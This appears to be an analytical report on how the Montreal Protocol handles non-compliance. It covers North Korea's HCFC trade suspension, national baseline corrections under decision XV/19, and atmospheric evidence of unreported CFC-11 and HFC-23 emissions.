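The excess in 2021 was trivial, at 0.01 tonnes of production and 0.03 tonnes of consumption. In March 2024 two North Korean representatives told the Secretariat in person that it was a calculation error. The government could have asked for a correction with an explanatory note, but never did.

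The excess was much larger in 2023. North Korea had promised to stop production but produced almost as much as before, and its consumption was 74 percent above the ceiling. It had still not reported its 2023 data at the end of 2024, so the parties also declared it in breach of its reporting duties, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/16*. They asked for the figures, an explanation of the 2021 excess and, if appropriate, a revised plan by 31 March 2025.

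North Korea later supplied the 2023 data. At the committee's first meeting of 2025, its representative described a partial ban on imports and some work to raise public awareness. He said the country had received no technology or financial cooperation, which it considered a basic condition for carrying out its plan. The committee warned that it would recommend measure C unless North Korea responded to its requests, but it received no further response.

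North Korea's representative had given a general reason for the country's difficulties, but the country had sent no revised plan and no formal explanation of the individual figures. The committee had made five recommendations on the matter, and the parties had issued cautions in 2020, 2023 and 2024. In October 2025, several members said that North Korea had received enough requests and warnings.

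The terms of the suspension confirm that the limits were the main issue. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/12*, the suspension lasts until North Korea returns to compliance with the limits on HCFCs or the parties decide otherwise, so an explanation alone will not end it. Still, the size of the excess doesn't fully explain such a severe measure. North Korea's consumption in 2024 was only 1.4 percent above its limit and had been falling, while Saint Vincent and the Grenadines was 82 percent above its limit and received help. Saint Vincent's government answered the committee's questions, in one case during the meeting, and revised its plan when the parties asked. If North Korea had done the same, it would probably have received another caution.

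### What the suspension can stop

No party may now trade HCFCs with North Korea in either direction. The parties presented the measure as a way "to assist" the country in returning to compliance. This isn't as odd as it sounds, since imports count towards a country's consumption. North Korea's own figures for 2024 imply net imports of

51.43 − 21.61 = 29.82 tonnes

If those imports had stopped, its consumption would have fallen to 21.61 tonnes, far below the limit of 50.70. But a trade ban does not stop domestic production, which would still have been above 17.90 tonnes.

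The Secretariat told the committee in July 2026 that no party had reported exporting HCFCs to North Korea after 2021, although parties name a destination for almost all the exports they report. The imports in North Korea's figures must therefore have come from sellers who did not report them or from smugglers, unless the figures are wrong. The Secretariat will tell the committee about any trade with North Korea that a party reports, but this can do little about unreported trade.

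Lifting the suspension also depends on North Korea's own reports. The committee has to use the country's Article 7 data to judge whether it has returned to compliance, so a government that wanted to resume trade could report lower figures. Under Kyoto, a suspended state had to show outside reviewers how it had arrived at its figures before it could trade again. The Montreal committee could ask North Korea for an invitation to collect information in the country, but it cannot require one.

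### Sanctions and the search for a contact

North Korea rejected the suspension in December 2025 as "wholly unacceptable" but said it would continue to carry out its obligations. It argued that its cuts had always depended on outside help with equipment and technology, which it had not received. In July 2026 its diplomats told the Secretariat that UN Security Council sanctions had blocked this help and that the country could not return to compliance without it.

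This argument has considerable support. The Multilateral Fund had approved about $23.6 million for North Korea by 2020, but sanctions later stopped all of the agencies' work on phasing out HCFCs there. When North Korea submitted its plan, it said it would need the Fund's help, and the committee's president repeated this to the Meeting of the Parties that accepted the plan. The parties also made any assistance subject to the Security Council's resolutions. They therefore knew from the start that the help might not arrive, yet they held the country to a schedule that relied on it.

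The sanctions do not explain why North Korea failed to correct a small error in its 2021 figures or send a revised plan with slower cuts. UNEP could still have offered information and a place at network meetings, but the government did not ask for either. North Korea kept to its ceilings in 2022, and the lack of money and equipment plausibly explains why it missed the much stricter targets of 2023. But that lack hardly explains why it left the committee's letters unanswered.

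The committee had no precedent to follow when it discussed the case in July 2026. The Secretariat's staff had recently met several times with a member of North Korea's mission to Thailand, after many failed attempts to make contact. The staff explained that they had no power over the sanctions but offered to help work out a new plan that took them into account. One committee member suggested asking a country with better connections to mediate, and another proposed an online workshop.

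The committee strongly urged North Korea to set up a reliable channel of communication. If North Korea did not do so within 60 days, or did not send a sufficient reply, the Secretariat was to look for other ways to reach the government, possibly through a third country. The committee also asked for a summary of the sanctions and their likely effect on a new plan, and for an assessment of whether a workshop was feasible. It left the suspension in place because only the Meeting of the Parties could lift it.

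At the same meeting, the committee used similar wording for San Marino, whose confirmation of a licensing system for HFCs had been due since July 2021. San Marino had not answered the latest notification or the March 2026 reminder. The Secretariat knew that the email address worked because the official who received the messages also submitted the country's data every year.

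## How wrong figures are corrected under the Montreal Protocol

A state that finds a mistake in its Article 7 data for a single year can send the Ozone Secretariat a new figure with an explanatory note. Correcting a baseline is harder, because the baseline determines every later limit. The state has to convince the Implementation Committee with documents, and the Meeting of the Parties has to approve the change.

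### Zambia's double counting

On 30 May 2025, Zambia reported that its HFC consumption in 2024 was equivalent to 1,166,837 tonnes of carbon dioxide, 67 percent above its limit of 699,513. When the Secretariat asked about the figure, the government blamed a typing error and promised an official letter. It sent new data on 31 October, the first day of the committee's meeting. The Ozone Secretariat reported that the new total, 857,857 tonnes, was still 23 percent above the limit. The following week, the parties declared Zambia in non-compliance and cautioned it that they might later consider suspending trade, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decisions adopted by the Thirty-Seventh Meeting of the Parties* (2025).

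Zambia gave a fuller explanation in a letter of 24 March 2026. Its officials had reported refrigerant mixtures and then reported the components of those mixtures again as separate gases. The common refrigerant R-410A, for example, is half HFC-32 and half HFC-125, which have treaty weights of 675 and 3,500. Ten tonnes of it should count as

5 × 675 + 5 × 3,500 = 20,875 tonnes

of carbon dioxide equivalent. An official who enters ten tonnes of the mixture and also five tonnes of each component reports 41,750.

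The government removed the duplicates and checked the result against import records from the Zambia Revenue Authority and data from the national statistics agency. The corrected total for 2024 was within the limit, and in July 2026 the committee decided the case needed no further action. One paragraph of the Ozone Secretariat's report of that meeting gives 2023 as the year of the original excess, but the parties' decision and Zambia's correction both concern 2024.

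The committee did not hold the change of explanation against Zambia. It closed the case even though Zambia's first figure for 2025 had again appeared to exceed the limit and the government had needed to correct it. Eritrea also corrected its data for both years. A corrected total can clear a state of a breach, but it does not show that officials will classify next year's imports correctly.

By July 2026, six parties suspected of exceeding their limits in 2024 had sent corrected data: Eritrea, Mozambique, Namibia, Sri Lanka, Uganda and Zambia. The Secretariat writes to states whose figures are above a limit, so the errors it uncovers tend to be overcounts. It is therefore not suspicious in itself that so many corrections helped the states that made them. A state that has undercounted, and so appears to comply, receives no such letter, which makes the procedure much better at finding overcounts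 than undercounts.

### What a higher baseline is worth

For most developing countries, average consumption from 2020 to 2022 counts towards the HFC baseline, so a state that adds 300 tonnes to its figure for 2022 raises its baseline by 100 tonnes. The treaty holds these countries at 100 percent of the baseline from 2024 to 2028, then lowers the limit to 90 percent until 2034, 70 percent until 2039, 50 percent until 2044 and 20 percent after that. By the end of 2044 the change has therefore allowed the state to consume an extra

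5 × 100 + 6 × 90 + 5 × 70 + 5 × 50 = 1,640 tonnes

and it allows another 20 tonnes every year from then on. Understating consumption by 300 tonnes in a single later year would hide only those 300 tonnes.

A higher baseline can also bring a country into compliance retroactively. Bosnia and Herzegovina and Morocco were both suspected of exceeding their limits until the parties approved higher baselines for them, and under the new limits both had complied.

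Quite a few governments could benefit in this way. EIA (2025), a briefing from the campaign group Environmental Investigation Agency, counted 14 countries with consumption above their baselines among 122 that had reported the necessary data. Some of those baselines may be low simply because imports were low during the pandemic. A country in that position has accurate figures, so it cannot properly ask for a correction, only for a deferral like the one the parties gave Saint Lucia.

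### What decision XV/19 requires

In 2001 the parties agreed that requests to change a baseline should go through the committee. Two years later they set out what a state has to provide. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XV/19*, the state must:

- identify the years with incorrect data and propose a new figure for each;
- explain why the old figures are wrong, including how officials collected and checked them;
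- explain why the new figures are right, again with the method behind them;
- supply documents that support the method and its results.

The documents can include invoices, customs and shipping papers, and surveys. Papers from a trading partner also count. The state can also submit information on its economy, its past consumption and production, and business activity in the industries that use the chemicals. These broader statistics can show whether a new figure is plausible, but not whether a particular shipment arrived.

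The parties recognised that governments collect data in different ways and that original documents may no longer exist. The committee can therefore ask the agencies that helped with the data to comment on the explanation and, where appropriate, endorse it. If the committee still needs more information, the state can invite one of its representatives to visit and look for it, though no such visit is known to have happened.

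States can also inspect sites themselves. Turkmenistan asked to raise its 1998 figure for methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer, from zero to 14.3 tonnes weighted by ozone-depleting potential. It had inspected the sites where people used the chemical, and the parties accepted its evidence, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XIX/24*.

### The eleven revisions of November 2025

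In decision XXXVII/9 the parties approved new baseline data for eleven countries. The decision lists the old and new figures for each year, from which the effect on the baselines can be calculated:

| Party | Change in baseline, in tonnes of CO2 equivalent a year |
|---|---|
| Nigeria | +9,799,000 |
| Morocco | +889,000 |
| Bosnia and Herzegovina | +22,600 |
| Marshall Islands | +5,100 |
| Vanuatu | +3,050 |
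| Nauru | +1,170 |
| Tuvalu | +440 |
| Kiribati | +330 |
| Niue | +35 |
| Guinea | −28,000 |
| Brazil | −3,447,000 |

Nine of the eleven baselines went up, and together the changes raised the amount these countries may consume by about 7.2 million tonnes a year until 2028. Nigeria accounts for most of the increase. Its figure for 2020 alone rose from 2.6 million to 13.3 million tonnes, and its higher baseline will have added about 161 million tonnes to its limits by 2044.

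The reasons for the revisions were often mundane. In Bosnia and Herzegovina, a customs officer had used the wrong tariff codes, and late clearance had pushed a 2022 import into the 2023 records. The government produced packing lists and a road transport document from China. It also found that its 2009 records included an export that had taken place only in 2010, and Serbia's ozone office confirmed this. This evidence is good because some of it came from people outside the country.

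Morocco's customs codes had grouped refrigerant mixtures together, which hid the individual gases, and its data for 2022 had left out mixtures altogether. It supplied invoices that confirmed the corrected figures. Brazil lowered its figures because it had counted licences that were later cancelled or that expired unused after 180 days.

Guinea's case shows how correcting only one set of wrong figures can produce a misleading baseline. Its HFC figures were too low, and correcting them alone would have raised its baseline by about 437,000 tonnes. But its old HCFC figures were far too high, and because 65 percent of the HCFC baseline counts towards the HFC one, correcting them lowered the baseline by about 465,000 tonnes. Earlier in 2025 the committee had asked Guinea for more evidence on HFCs and had also asked it to request a correction to the HCFC data, as Guinea had already agreed to do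 in its plan for reducing HFCs. The two corrections together lowered Guinea's baseline by 1.5 percent, whereas the HFC correction alone would have raised it by almost a quarter.

### Belize, Armenia, Somalia and Mali

The committee had five requests before it in July 2026. It postponed South Africa's at that country's request and considered the other four:

| Party | Change requested | Main evidence | Committee's response |
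|---|---|---|---|
| Belize | Baseline down 67 percent | Import licences and invoices | Recommended approval |
| Armenia | Baseline up 56 percent | A survey and a few sales records | Insufficient; wait for independent verification |
| Somalia | 2022 figure up 172 percent | A verification report | Insufficient; send documents |
| Mali | Baseline up 273.5 percent | Signed declarations from importers | Insufficient; send documents |

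Belize's ozone office compared its summary sheets with the original invoices, packing lists and licences, and found that staff had used the wrong unit conversions. The largest error was for 2021, when the country reported 1,137,903 tonnes instead of 112,035. The figures for 2020 and 2022 were slightly too low. The Secretariat reconciled the records itself and got the same amounts, so the committee sent a draft decision to the November 2026 Meeting of the Parties.

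Armenia first brought its request to the committee in 2024. It wanted to add 266,218 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent to its baseline. If all of that were HFC-134a, it would be about 186 tonnes of gas a year. Armenia had invoices from one importer for about 33 tonnes in 2020. It also asked two online marketplaces in Russia for their sales records. One used AI tools to search its records and found seven tonnes delivered to Armenia between 2020 and 2025, but warned that the list was incomplete. The other provided no data.

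These gaps may have arisen because Armenia shares a customs territory with the other members of the Eurasian Economic Union and does not monitor trade with them. Controlled gases still need a permit from the destination country, but officials had enforced this rule poorly. An Armenian representative estimated that 90 percent of purchases had gone through the two marketplaces.

Armenia's government based its new figures on a survey of how industries used HFCs. One committee member pointed out that a survey of gas in equipment and storage can give a very different result from the treaty's definition of consumption. For example, gas that sits in an air conditioner in 2022 may have entered the country in 2018. Members sympathised with Armenia but worried that if they accepted its figures, other countries in customs unions would expect the same treatment.

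The Multilateral Fund's verification of Armenia's consumption offered a practical way forward, because the Fund had agreed to include the baseline years. In such verifications, an independent expert typically interviews customs officers, ozone officials and importers. The results should be available in 2027, and Armenia can then keep or change its request. Until then the old baseline applies. The committee could not yet tell whether Armenia had exceeded it in 2024 because the country had not yet submitted its report for that year.

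Somalia asked to revise only its 2022 figure. The increase of 600,824 tonnes would raise its baseline by a third of that amount, or about 200,000 tonnes a year. The government argued that its original figure was well below those of previous years, even though the number of refrigerators and air conditioners had kept growing. This is a reason to suspect an error, but it doesn't establish the correct figure. To support its new figure, Somalia had sent only the report of its own data verification.

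### Would Mali's new baseline be enough?

Mali reported HFC consumption of 1,773,126 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent for 2024, against a limit of 399,935. An increase of 273.5 percent means multiplying the old baseline by 3.735:

399,935 × 3.735 = 1,493,757 tonnes

If the increase were approved, Mali's consumption would still be 279,369 tonnes, or 19 percent, above the new limit. The original limit would have to rise by about 343 percent to cover all of Mali's consumption. Approval would remove about 80 percent of the excess, but Mali would still be out of compliance for 2024, and the government would still need a plan to reduce consumption.

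The remaining gap is weak evidence that Mali acted in good faith, since a government that chose its baseline to fit its consumption would probably have chosen one high enough to cover it. But Mali could have exaggerated its baseline and still fallen short, so the gap does not show that the new number is right.

In October 2025 Mali told the Secretariat that it had regarded its baseline data as provisional. The committee had already agreed to stop treating any data as provisional, but the Secretariat had not written to Mali about the change because Mali had never used that label. Mali later explained that it had lacked the money for a survey when it first reported. It afterwards carried one out with support from UNEP and extrapolated the results to businesses the survey had not covered.

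The original figure was probably too low, because Mali did not require import authorisations for HFCs in the baseline years and reported a working licensing system only in July 2024. But the only documents it sent with its request were signed declarations from importers, which other countries had usually combined with invoices or survey reports. Importers also benefit from a higher national limit, because it lets them sell more HFCs.

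Mali's plan to seek a new baseline may have affected how the parties treated it. In November 2025 they cautioned Zambia, whose reported consumption was 23 percent above its limit, but not Mali, whose consumption was more than four times its limit. They invited Mali to submit either a baseline request or a plan for returning to compliance, and it chose the request. In July 2026 the committee gave it until 15 September to supply more evidence. A state can therefore gain time by disputing its baseline, even if the request fails.

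### Secret records and lost records

Somalia cited commercial confidentiality as one obstacle to sending documents. Decision I/11, which the treaty's members adopted at their first meeting, requires the Secretariat to treat confidential data with professional secrecy, and the data remain confidential when they reach the committee. The Secretariat had explained this to Somalia, so fear of publication was a poor reason for withholding invoices.

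Somalia's other, more serious difficulty was that its environment officials could not easily get records of imported chemicals and certain gases from the intelligence agency that keeps them. They had turned to the customs authorities instead. A UN promise to keep data secret does not help officials who have no access to the records.

Secrecy also has a drawback for outsiders, who can read the committee's conclusions but cannot check the invoices behind them. Even the committee depends heavily on the Secretariat. When the committee considered Guinea's request, one member said it would be helpful to see the Secretariat's analysis in similar cases in future.

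Mali said that conflict since 2012 had disrupted record-keeping and made invoices and customs papers unavailable. One committee member noted that the government was not present in every region of the country, and others supported giving Mali more time. UNEP's representative described Mali as very responsive. The committee still asked for documents and suggested shipping or customs papers from Mali's trading partners.

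Guinea had also lost records, in a fire at its customs office, and the pandemic had prevented companies from finding some invoices. Its importers could still report how many cylinders they had brought in, which gases these contained and how much they weighed. The Secretariat added up the amounts and found that they matched Guinea's claim. Some committee members asked why Guinea should fare better than Armenia when both countries' figures had discrepancies. Others replied that Armenia's discrepancy was much larger.

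A country can overcome the loss of official papers if someone else kept detailed records. For Mali and Somalia, the most promising source is their trading partners. In May 2026 the Secretariat sent 161 countries a compilation of what others had reported exporting to them in 2024. Similar records for 2020 to 2022 could help, but they would probably be incomplete. Morocco's original baseline rested partly on data from exporting countries and later rose by 42 percent. Smuggled gas would not appear in such records.

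If no records exist, rejecting a true figure forces a poor country to cut its use of refrigerants to meet a limit that was set too low. Accepting an unsupported figure would encourage other governments with weak customs controls to ask for higher limits. An independent verification like Armenia's is better than repeatedly asking for papers that may not exist, although it would be harder to do in a conflict zone.

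### Evidence, honesty and the direction of a correction

The committee compares figures with documents. Decision XV/19 does not require a state to prove that its mistake was honest, and the committee's reports of these cases contain no finding that a government lied or acted in good faith. This spares states an accusation and lets a government with a bad reputation correct a real error.

A country's good faith affects how patient the committee is more than whether it accepts the country's figures. The committee let Armenia's representatives explain their difficulties in person, gave Mali and Somalia more time, and thanked all three for their efforts, but it still did not accept their figures. It held North Korea's silence against the country.

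The Montreal rules also treat increases and decreases in a baseline alike. Kyoto's reviewers never made an adjustment that favoured the state, but a Montreal party can receive a higher limit if its documents support one. In decisions made in November 2025 and July 2026, the committee supported all three countries whose baselines would fall and nine of the twelve whose baselines would rise. These are too few cases to show that the committee prefers decreases. The three unsuccessful countries also had the weakest records, and committee members observed that difficult requests usually came from places with poor customs controls, licensing and enforcement.

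The committee should still demand more proof for a correction that raises a country's baseline than for one that lowers it. Belize asked to give up two-thirds of its baseline, so there was little reason to suspect it of inventing the error. Mali's government and importers both stood to gain from a higher figure, so their unsupported word is weaker evidence, whether or not they are honest. Decision XV/19 does not make this distinction, but the committee's handling of Guinea suggests that its members watch for corrections that include only the changes that benefit the country.

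Overstated baselines remain harder to find. A baseline review normally begins with a request from the state concerned, and a government that reports an overstated baseline loses part of its allowance. Belize's own staff found the error in its baseline. If they had not reported it, the Secretariat's routine check for excess consumption would not have caught it, because the country's yearly consumption would have stayed far below the inflated limit.

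## When atmospheric measurements contradict national reports

Kyoto's reviewers and the Montreal Protocol's committee checked governments' figures mainly against other documents. A factory that keeps no records, or false ones, can pass this check, but its gas still reaches the atmosphere. In two cases, scientists have found far more of a controlled gas in the air than the Montreal parties' reports could explain. The gases were CFC-11, which manufacturers once used to make insulating foam, and HFC-23, an unwanted by-product of making a refrigerant.

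### The slow decline of CFC-11

Countries had to stop producing CFC-11 by 2010, and reported production had been close to zero since 2006. Old foam still leaks the gas, and the treaty allows these leaks. Scientists call the stored gas the "bank", and one estimate put it at 1.42 million tonnes in 2008. As the bank empties, the leaks should shrink and the concentration in the air should fall faster.

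Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found that it was falling more slowly. Measurements at remote stations showed a steady drop of 2.1 parts per trillion a year from 2002 to 2012, but only 1.0 a year between mid-2015 and mid-2017. To turn such measurements into emissions, scientists use a simple balance:

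emissions = amount destroyed + change in the amount in the air

Sunlight destroys CFC-11 high in the atmosphere, and an average molecule lasts about 57.5 years. In 2016 the air contained roughly 230 parts per trillion, and each part per trillion weighs about 23,000 tonnes, so destruction removed about

230 × 23,000 ÷ 57.5 = 92,000 tonnes a year

The amount in the air was falling by only about 23,000 tonnes a year, so new emissions must have made up the other 69,000. The scientists' fuller calculation gave emissions of 67,000 tonnes a year for 2014 to 2016, up from 54,000 for 2002 to 2012, an increase of 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes a year. The 5,000 is one standard deviation, so there is about a two-in-three chance that the true increase was between 8,000 and 18,000 tonnes.

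Slower destruction would also have slowed the decline. The team's simulations showed that changes in high-altitude winds could account for up to half of the apparent increase in emissions. The winds could not account for all of it, because the difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown by 50 percent, and simulations with constant emissions did not reproduce this growth. Most industry is in the north, so new emissions raise the concentration there first.

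The Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii provided a further clue. Every autumn, some of the air reaching it carries pollution from eastern Asia, including the refrigerant HCFC-22. After 2012, samples with more HCFC-22 also began to contain more CFC-11.

The team considered whether the rise had an innocent cause. Old foam could have caused it only if the share of its CFC-11 that leaked each year had doubled in 15 years. Demolition of old buildings should have raised emissions first in the developed countries that had used most of the foam, but US emissions fell between 2008 and 2014. Chemical plants can make some CFC-11 by accident, but probably too little to explain the rise. The team concluded that someone was producing CFC-11 and not reporting it.

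### Tracing the gas to eastern China

Mauna Loa is too far from Asia to show how much any one country emits. Two stations closer to China, at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, measure the air frequently enough to record individual plumes of pollution. Scientists can use weather data to simulate where the air in each measurement has been. They then look for the map of emissions that best reproduces the peaks and troughs in the stations' measurements.

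Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) used this method in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* to estimate that eastern China emitted 7,000 ± 3,000 tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014 to 2017 than in 2008 to 2012. The increase came mainly from Shandong, Hebei and the surrounding provinces, according to the scientists' article for general readers, Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*. Eastern China's increase accounted for at least 40 to 60 percent of the global rise. The scientists could not locate the rest because few stations elsewhere measured often enough and close enough to possible sources.

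*China's enforcement of international environmental agreements* (Yang, 2024) describes how investigators from the campaign group EIA had meanwhile bought chemicals from Chinese sellers online and sent them for testing. They found CFC-11 in the ready-mixed ingredients for rigid foam. EIA suggested that China's tighter building standards and the start of its phase-out of HCFC-141b, the legal foaming agent, had pushed up prices and made the banned gas attractive again.

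EIA estimated China's emissions at 10,307 to 12,165 tonnes a year. This is somewhat above the later central estimate, based on the stations' measurements, of the increase in eastern China, but both methods, which had little in common, indicated production on an industrial scale.

### China's inspections and the fall in emissions

EIA handed out its report at a meeting of the parties in July 2018. China's delegation condemned it as "baseless accusations" and said the government had already followed up on all 19 companies EIA had named to it. Nine showed no sign of CFC-11, one was awaiting test results and nine were still under investigation. The delegation spoke more favourably of the scientific paper, but suggested that scientists warn the governments concerned before publishing.

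Between August and October 2018, Chinese officials inspected 1,172 companies. They found products containing CFC-11 at ten of them, and two production sites with 29.9 tonnes in all. In November China told the other parties that its monitoring of ozone-depleting substances was "extremely weak". Officials used portable detectors in a second national campaign in 2019. The government also set up a hotline that paid for tips, and it clarified that the ban on producing without a permit covered chemicals already phased out.

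Global CFC-11 emissions then fell by 18,000 ± 6,000 tonnes from 2018 to 2019, according to Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2021) in *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019*. The 2019 total of 52,000 tonnes was close to the average for 2008 to 2012. The correlation between CFC-11 and HCFC-22 at Mauna Loa disappeared in 2019, although the observatory was still receiving air from eastern Asia. Park and colleagues (2021), in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China*, found that eastern China's emissions had fallen to 5,000 ± 1,000 tonnes, within their earlier range.

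Montzka's team thought enforcement in China and elsewhere was probably the cause. The timing supports this, although the difference between the hemispheres seems to have started shrinking around mid-2018, before the first national campaign began in August. Some producers may have stopped when they heard the news. Weather also affects that difference, so nobody can date the turning point exactly.

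Inspectors never traced all the gas to its source. The 29.9 tonnes officials found in 2018 equal less than half a percent of one year's extra emissions from eastern China. Yang reports that the campaigns uncovered three production facilities, all small and hidden. EIA's later briefing, *Unexpected CFC-11 Emissions*, also notes that the official data did not match the scale of the emissions. Eastern China accounted for 60 ± 30 percent of the global fall in emissions, so producers elsewhere probably stopped too, and nobody has identified them.

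### Why there was no compliance case

CIRES, a research institute at the University of Colorado, called the episode the first known substantive violation of the Montreal Protocol. The parties made no such finding. Yang describes no case against China before the Implementation Committee and concludes that China avoided "formal attribution and penalty".

The parties handled the matter in their general meetings. The European Union put it on the agenda in July 2018. Samoa then warned that illegal production by large countries would waste the efforts of small island states, and Japan said it might become difficult to keep paying into the Multilateral Fund at the same level. In November the parties asked their scientific and technical panels to investigate, and encouraged atmospheric research. According to the Ozone Secretariat, they also asked for an overview of the procedures by which they "review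 and ensure continuing compliance". Apparently, they were not sure which procedures fitted a case like this.

The Secretariat's routine checks could not have started a case, because countries had reported almost no CFC-11 production. Another government could have complained, but in 2018 it would have had little evidence except EIA's samples and a scientific paper that pointed to eastern Asia as a whole. The parties' technical panel thought unreported manufacturing was the most likely explanation but did not conclude who was responsible, according to Dialogue Earth's *Ozone-depleting substances test China's commitment to global treaty*. By the time the 2019 study had traced much of the gas to eastern China, the Chinese government was already closing illegal producers.

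China did have to answer questions. It sent reports on its enforcement to the executive committee of the Multilateral Fund, which had paid for much of its move away from these chemicals. This probably protected the ozone layer as well as a formal case would have, and perhaps better, since the government could act without first admitting a breach. But the parties never established who had made the gas or how much they had made, whereas Kyoto's enforcement branch had formally recorded Canada's missing registry as a breach.

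### The gap in HFC-23

The second case is still open. Chemical plants generate about two tonnes of HFC-23 for every hundred tonnes of HCFC-22 they make. HFC-23 warms the climate 14,800 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. The Kigali Amendment requires countries to destroy it, but only "to the extent practicable", according to The Daily Climate's *China's chemical plants release dangerous greenhouse gas far above reported levels*.

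Countries also have to report how much their plants emit. A panel of technical experts that advises the parties compared these reports with measurements in TEAP's *Response to Decision XXXVII/2* (2026). For 2024 the reported emissions came to 1,003 tonnes, of which China accounted for 938, the United States for 57 and all other countries together for about nine. The atmospheric measurements give a very different total:

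| Source of the figure | Tonnes of HFC-23 a year |
|---|---|
| Reported emissions from plants, 2024 | 1,003 |
| Estimate for other industrial sources and uses | 500–2,500 |
| Formation in the air from other gases | Under about 200 |
| Emissions calculated from measurements, 2022–2024 | 14,000 ± 1,000 |

Even with the highest estimate for the other sources, more than 10,000 tonnes a year remain unexplained, equivalent to about 150 million tonnes of carbon dioxide.

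The gap between reported and measured HFC-23 emissions opened after 2014, when only reported emissions fell steeply. It peaked at 15,000 tonnes in 2019, according to *Countries Discuss the HFC-23 Blind Spot and More* (2024), a summary by the American environmental group NRDC. Measured emissions have since fallen from a peak of 17,000 tonnes a year, but they have hardly changed since 2022.

The measurements' margin of error is only about a tenth of the gap, so measurement error is unlikely to explain it. The extra gas could also come from somewhere other than HCFC-22 plants. The largest such source is probably the production of TFE and HFP, two chemicals used to make non-stick and heat-resistant plastics. TEAP puts this source at no more than 1,000 tonnes a year, and it has found no significant new source that started after 2015. Some HFC-23 also forms in the air when other fluorinated gases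 break down. The parties' Scientific Assessment Panel has halved its estimate of this source and still regards the new figure as an upper limit.

The HCFC-22 plants that reported generated 23,809 tonnes of HFC-23 in 2024. According to official emission figures, operators captured or destroyed about 96 percent of it, but if most of the unexplained gas came from these plants, about half escaped. No other known source is large enough to explain the gap, so it seems most likely that plants release much more than governments report. Incinerators might break down or stand idle, or gas might leak before reaching them.

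TEAP itself only questions whether the reports are complete. It could not tell whether all countries used the same methods or counted the same sources. It also could not fully explain large differences in average emissions per plant. China's figures average 41 tonnes per reporting facility and the European Union's less than half a tonne, while India reported exactly zero for its five facilities in 2023. Differences in equipment or counting methods could account for some of this.

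### Three years of requests

Talks on HFC-23 were among the most heated at the parties' 2024 meeting, according to IISD. The United States proposed a decision, China proposed its own, and the parties agreed on a compromise that encouraged "relevant" countries to measure HFC-23 in the air and study its sources. The parties also set aside $400,000 to assess sites for new monitoring stations, because several regions have none.

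In November 2025 they added $100,000 for that work. They also invited countries with HCFC-22 plants to explain how they estimated their emissions, and to report how much HFC-23 they had generated, captured, destroyed and stored. Both requests were voluntary. China, the European Union, Peru and Russia sent further information.

The parties had TEAP's new report when they met in Kigali in November 2026. According to the Ozone Secretariat, they encouraged countries to share emission estimates based on observations, again voluntarily, and asked the Scientific Assessment Panel for more analysis. They made no decision on monitoring stations. Delegates acknowledged that the stations mattered, but they could not agree on issues such as how a station would operate in its host country. They also discussed who would pay, who could use the data and who would be liable.

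Sharing estimates could help scientists find out why their results differ from the official figures. But none of the requests made in the three years requires a particular government to explain its own figures.

The failure to agree on stations matters most for regions that other countries can't monitor from nearby. The two stations that traced the CFC-11 to China were in South Korea and Japan, and China could not have stopped those countries from measuring the air that reached them. Much of Africa, South America and the rest of Asia has no neighbours taking such measurements, so a station there needs the consent of a government that may not want to know the result.

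### What Kyoto's reviewers could not see

Kyoto's expert review teams examined methods and records but did not measure emissions. Suppose a plant generates 1,000 tonnes of HFC-23 a year and reports that its incinerator destroyed 990. Reviewers could check the arithmetic, ask for the incinerator's log, and compare the result with those of similar plants abroad. They might notice that the operator had used the wrong formula or forgotten a production line. But if the incinerator had stood idle for three months while the log showed it running, the plant would have released about 250 tonnes more than it reported, and the documents would still have been consistent.

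Reviewers were better at spotting gaps, as when they compared Slovakia with its neighbours. But such comparisons work only if the other countries' figures are sound. If every country had left out the same source, none would have looked unusual.

Huggins (2015) argues in *The Desirability of Depoliticization* that the small expert review teams took on diplomatic work for which they had no clear rules, which raises doubts about how consistently they treated states. Better rules could have made the teams more consistent, but would not have revealed an emissions source missing from the records.

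Kyoto's rules also allowed little use of atmospheric measurements. If a state had submitted complete data and followed the agreed methods, an atmospheric estimate 20 percent above its reported emissions would not by itself have justified an adjustment.

There was good scientific reason for caution, because national totals for carbon dioxide and methane, Kyoto's two most important gases, are much harder to check against atmospheric measurements than totals for CFC-11 and HFC-23. Those two have practically no natural sources, so almost all of what stations detect comes from industry. But forests and soils absorb and release enormous amounts of carbon dioxide, and wetlands emit methane just as cattle do, so a station downwind of a country measures natural and human contributions together.

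### From an observation to a finding against a state

Atmospheric measurements can firmly establish that global emissions exceed reported totals without identifying the country responsible. Long-lived gases spread around the world, so a few remote stations are enough to calculate total emissions. Finding the source requires frequent measurements at stations that the emissions reach within a few days, and even these cover only part of a country. The stations at Gosan, South Korea, and Hateruma, Japan, detect emissions from eastern China much better than those from western China.

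The treaty's definitions also make attribution harder, because it limits the production and consumption of CFC-11, while the stations measure emissions. A plume over Shandong shows that CFC-11 escaped there. Someone there might have made it, bought it from another province or smuggled it in, and some of it might have leaked from old foam. Most of the CFC-11 in new foam stays there for years, so estimates of production depend on the share assumed to escape early. If a third escapes while workers make the gas and blow the foam, 7,000 tonnes of emissions imply 21,000 tonnes of production, but if half escapes, they imply 14,000. This is why estimates of the world's unreported production between 2013 and 2018 range from 25,000 to 100,000 tonnes a year.

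China's limit for CFC-11 was effectively zero, so a finding against China would have required only proof that factories there had made the gas after 2010, not an exact amount. The Chinese government supplied that proof, on a tiny scale, when its inspectors found two production sites. The Implementation Committee would have needed an invitation from China to look for such proof itself.

Getting from a measurement to a finding takes fewer steps for HFC-23, because countries have to report the emissions themselves. Researchers have traced about 40 percent of the excess in 2023 to eastern China, according to The Daily Climate. That would be at least 4,000 tonnes, more than four times what China reported for the whole country. Any emissions from western China would add to the difference. The government could reply that some of the gas came from plants that do not have to report, such as those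 that make TFE, but TEAP estimates that all such sources worldwide emit at most 2,500 tonnes.

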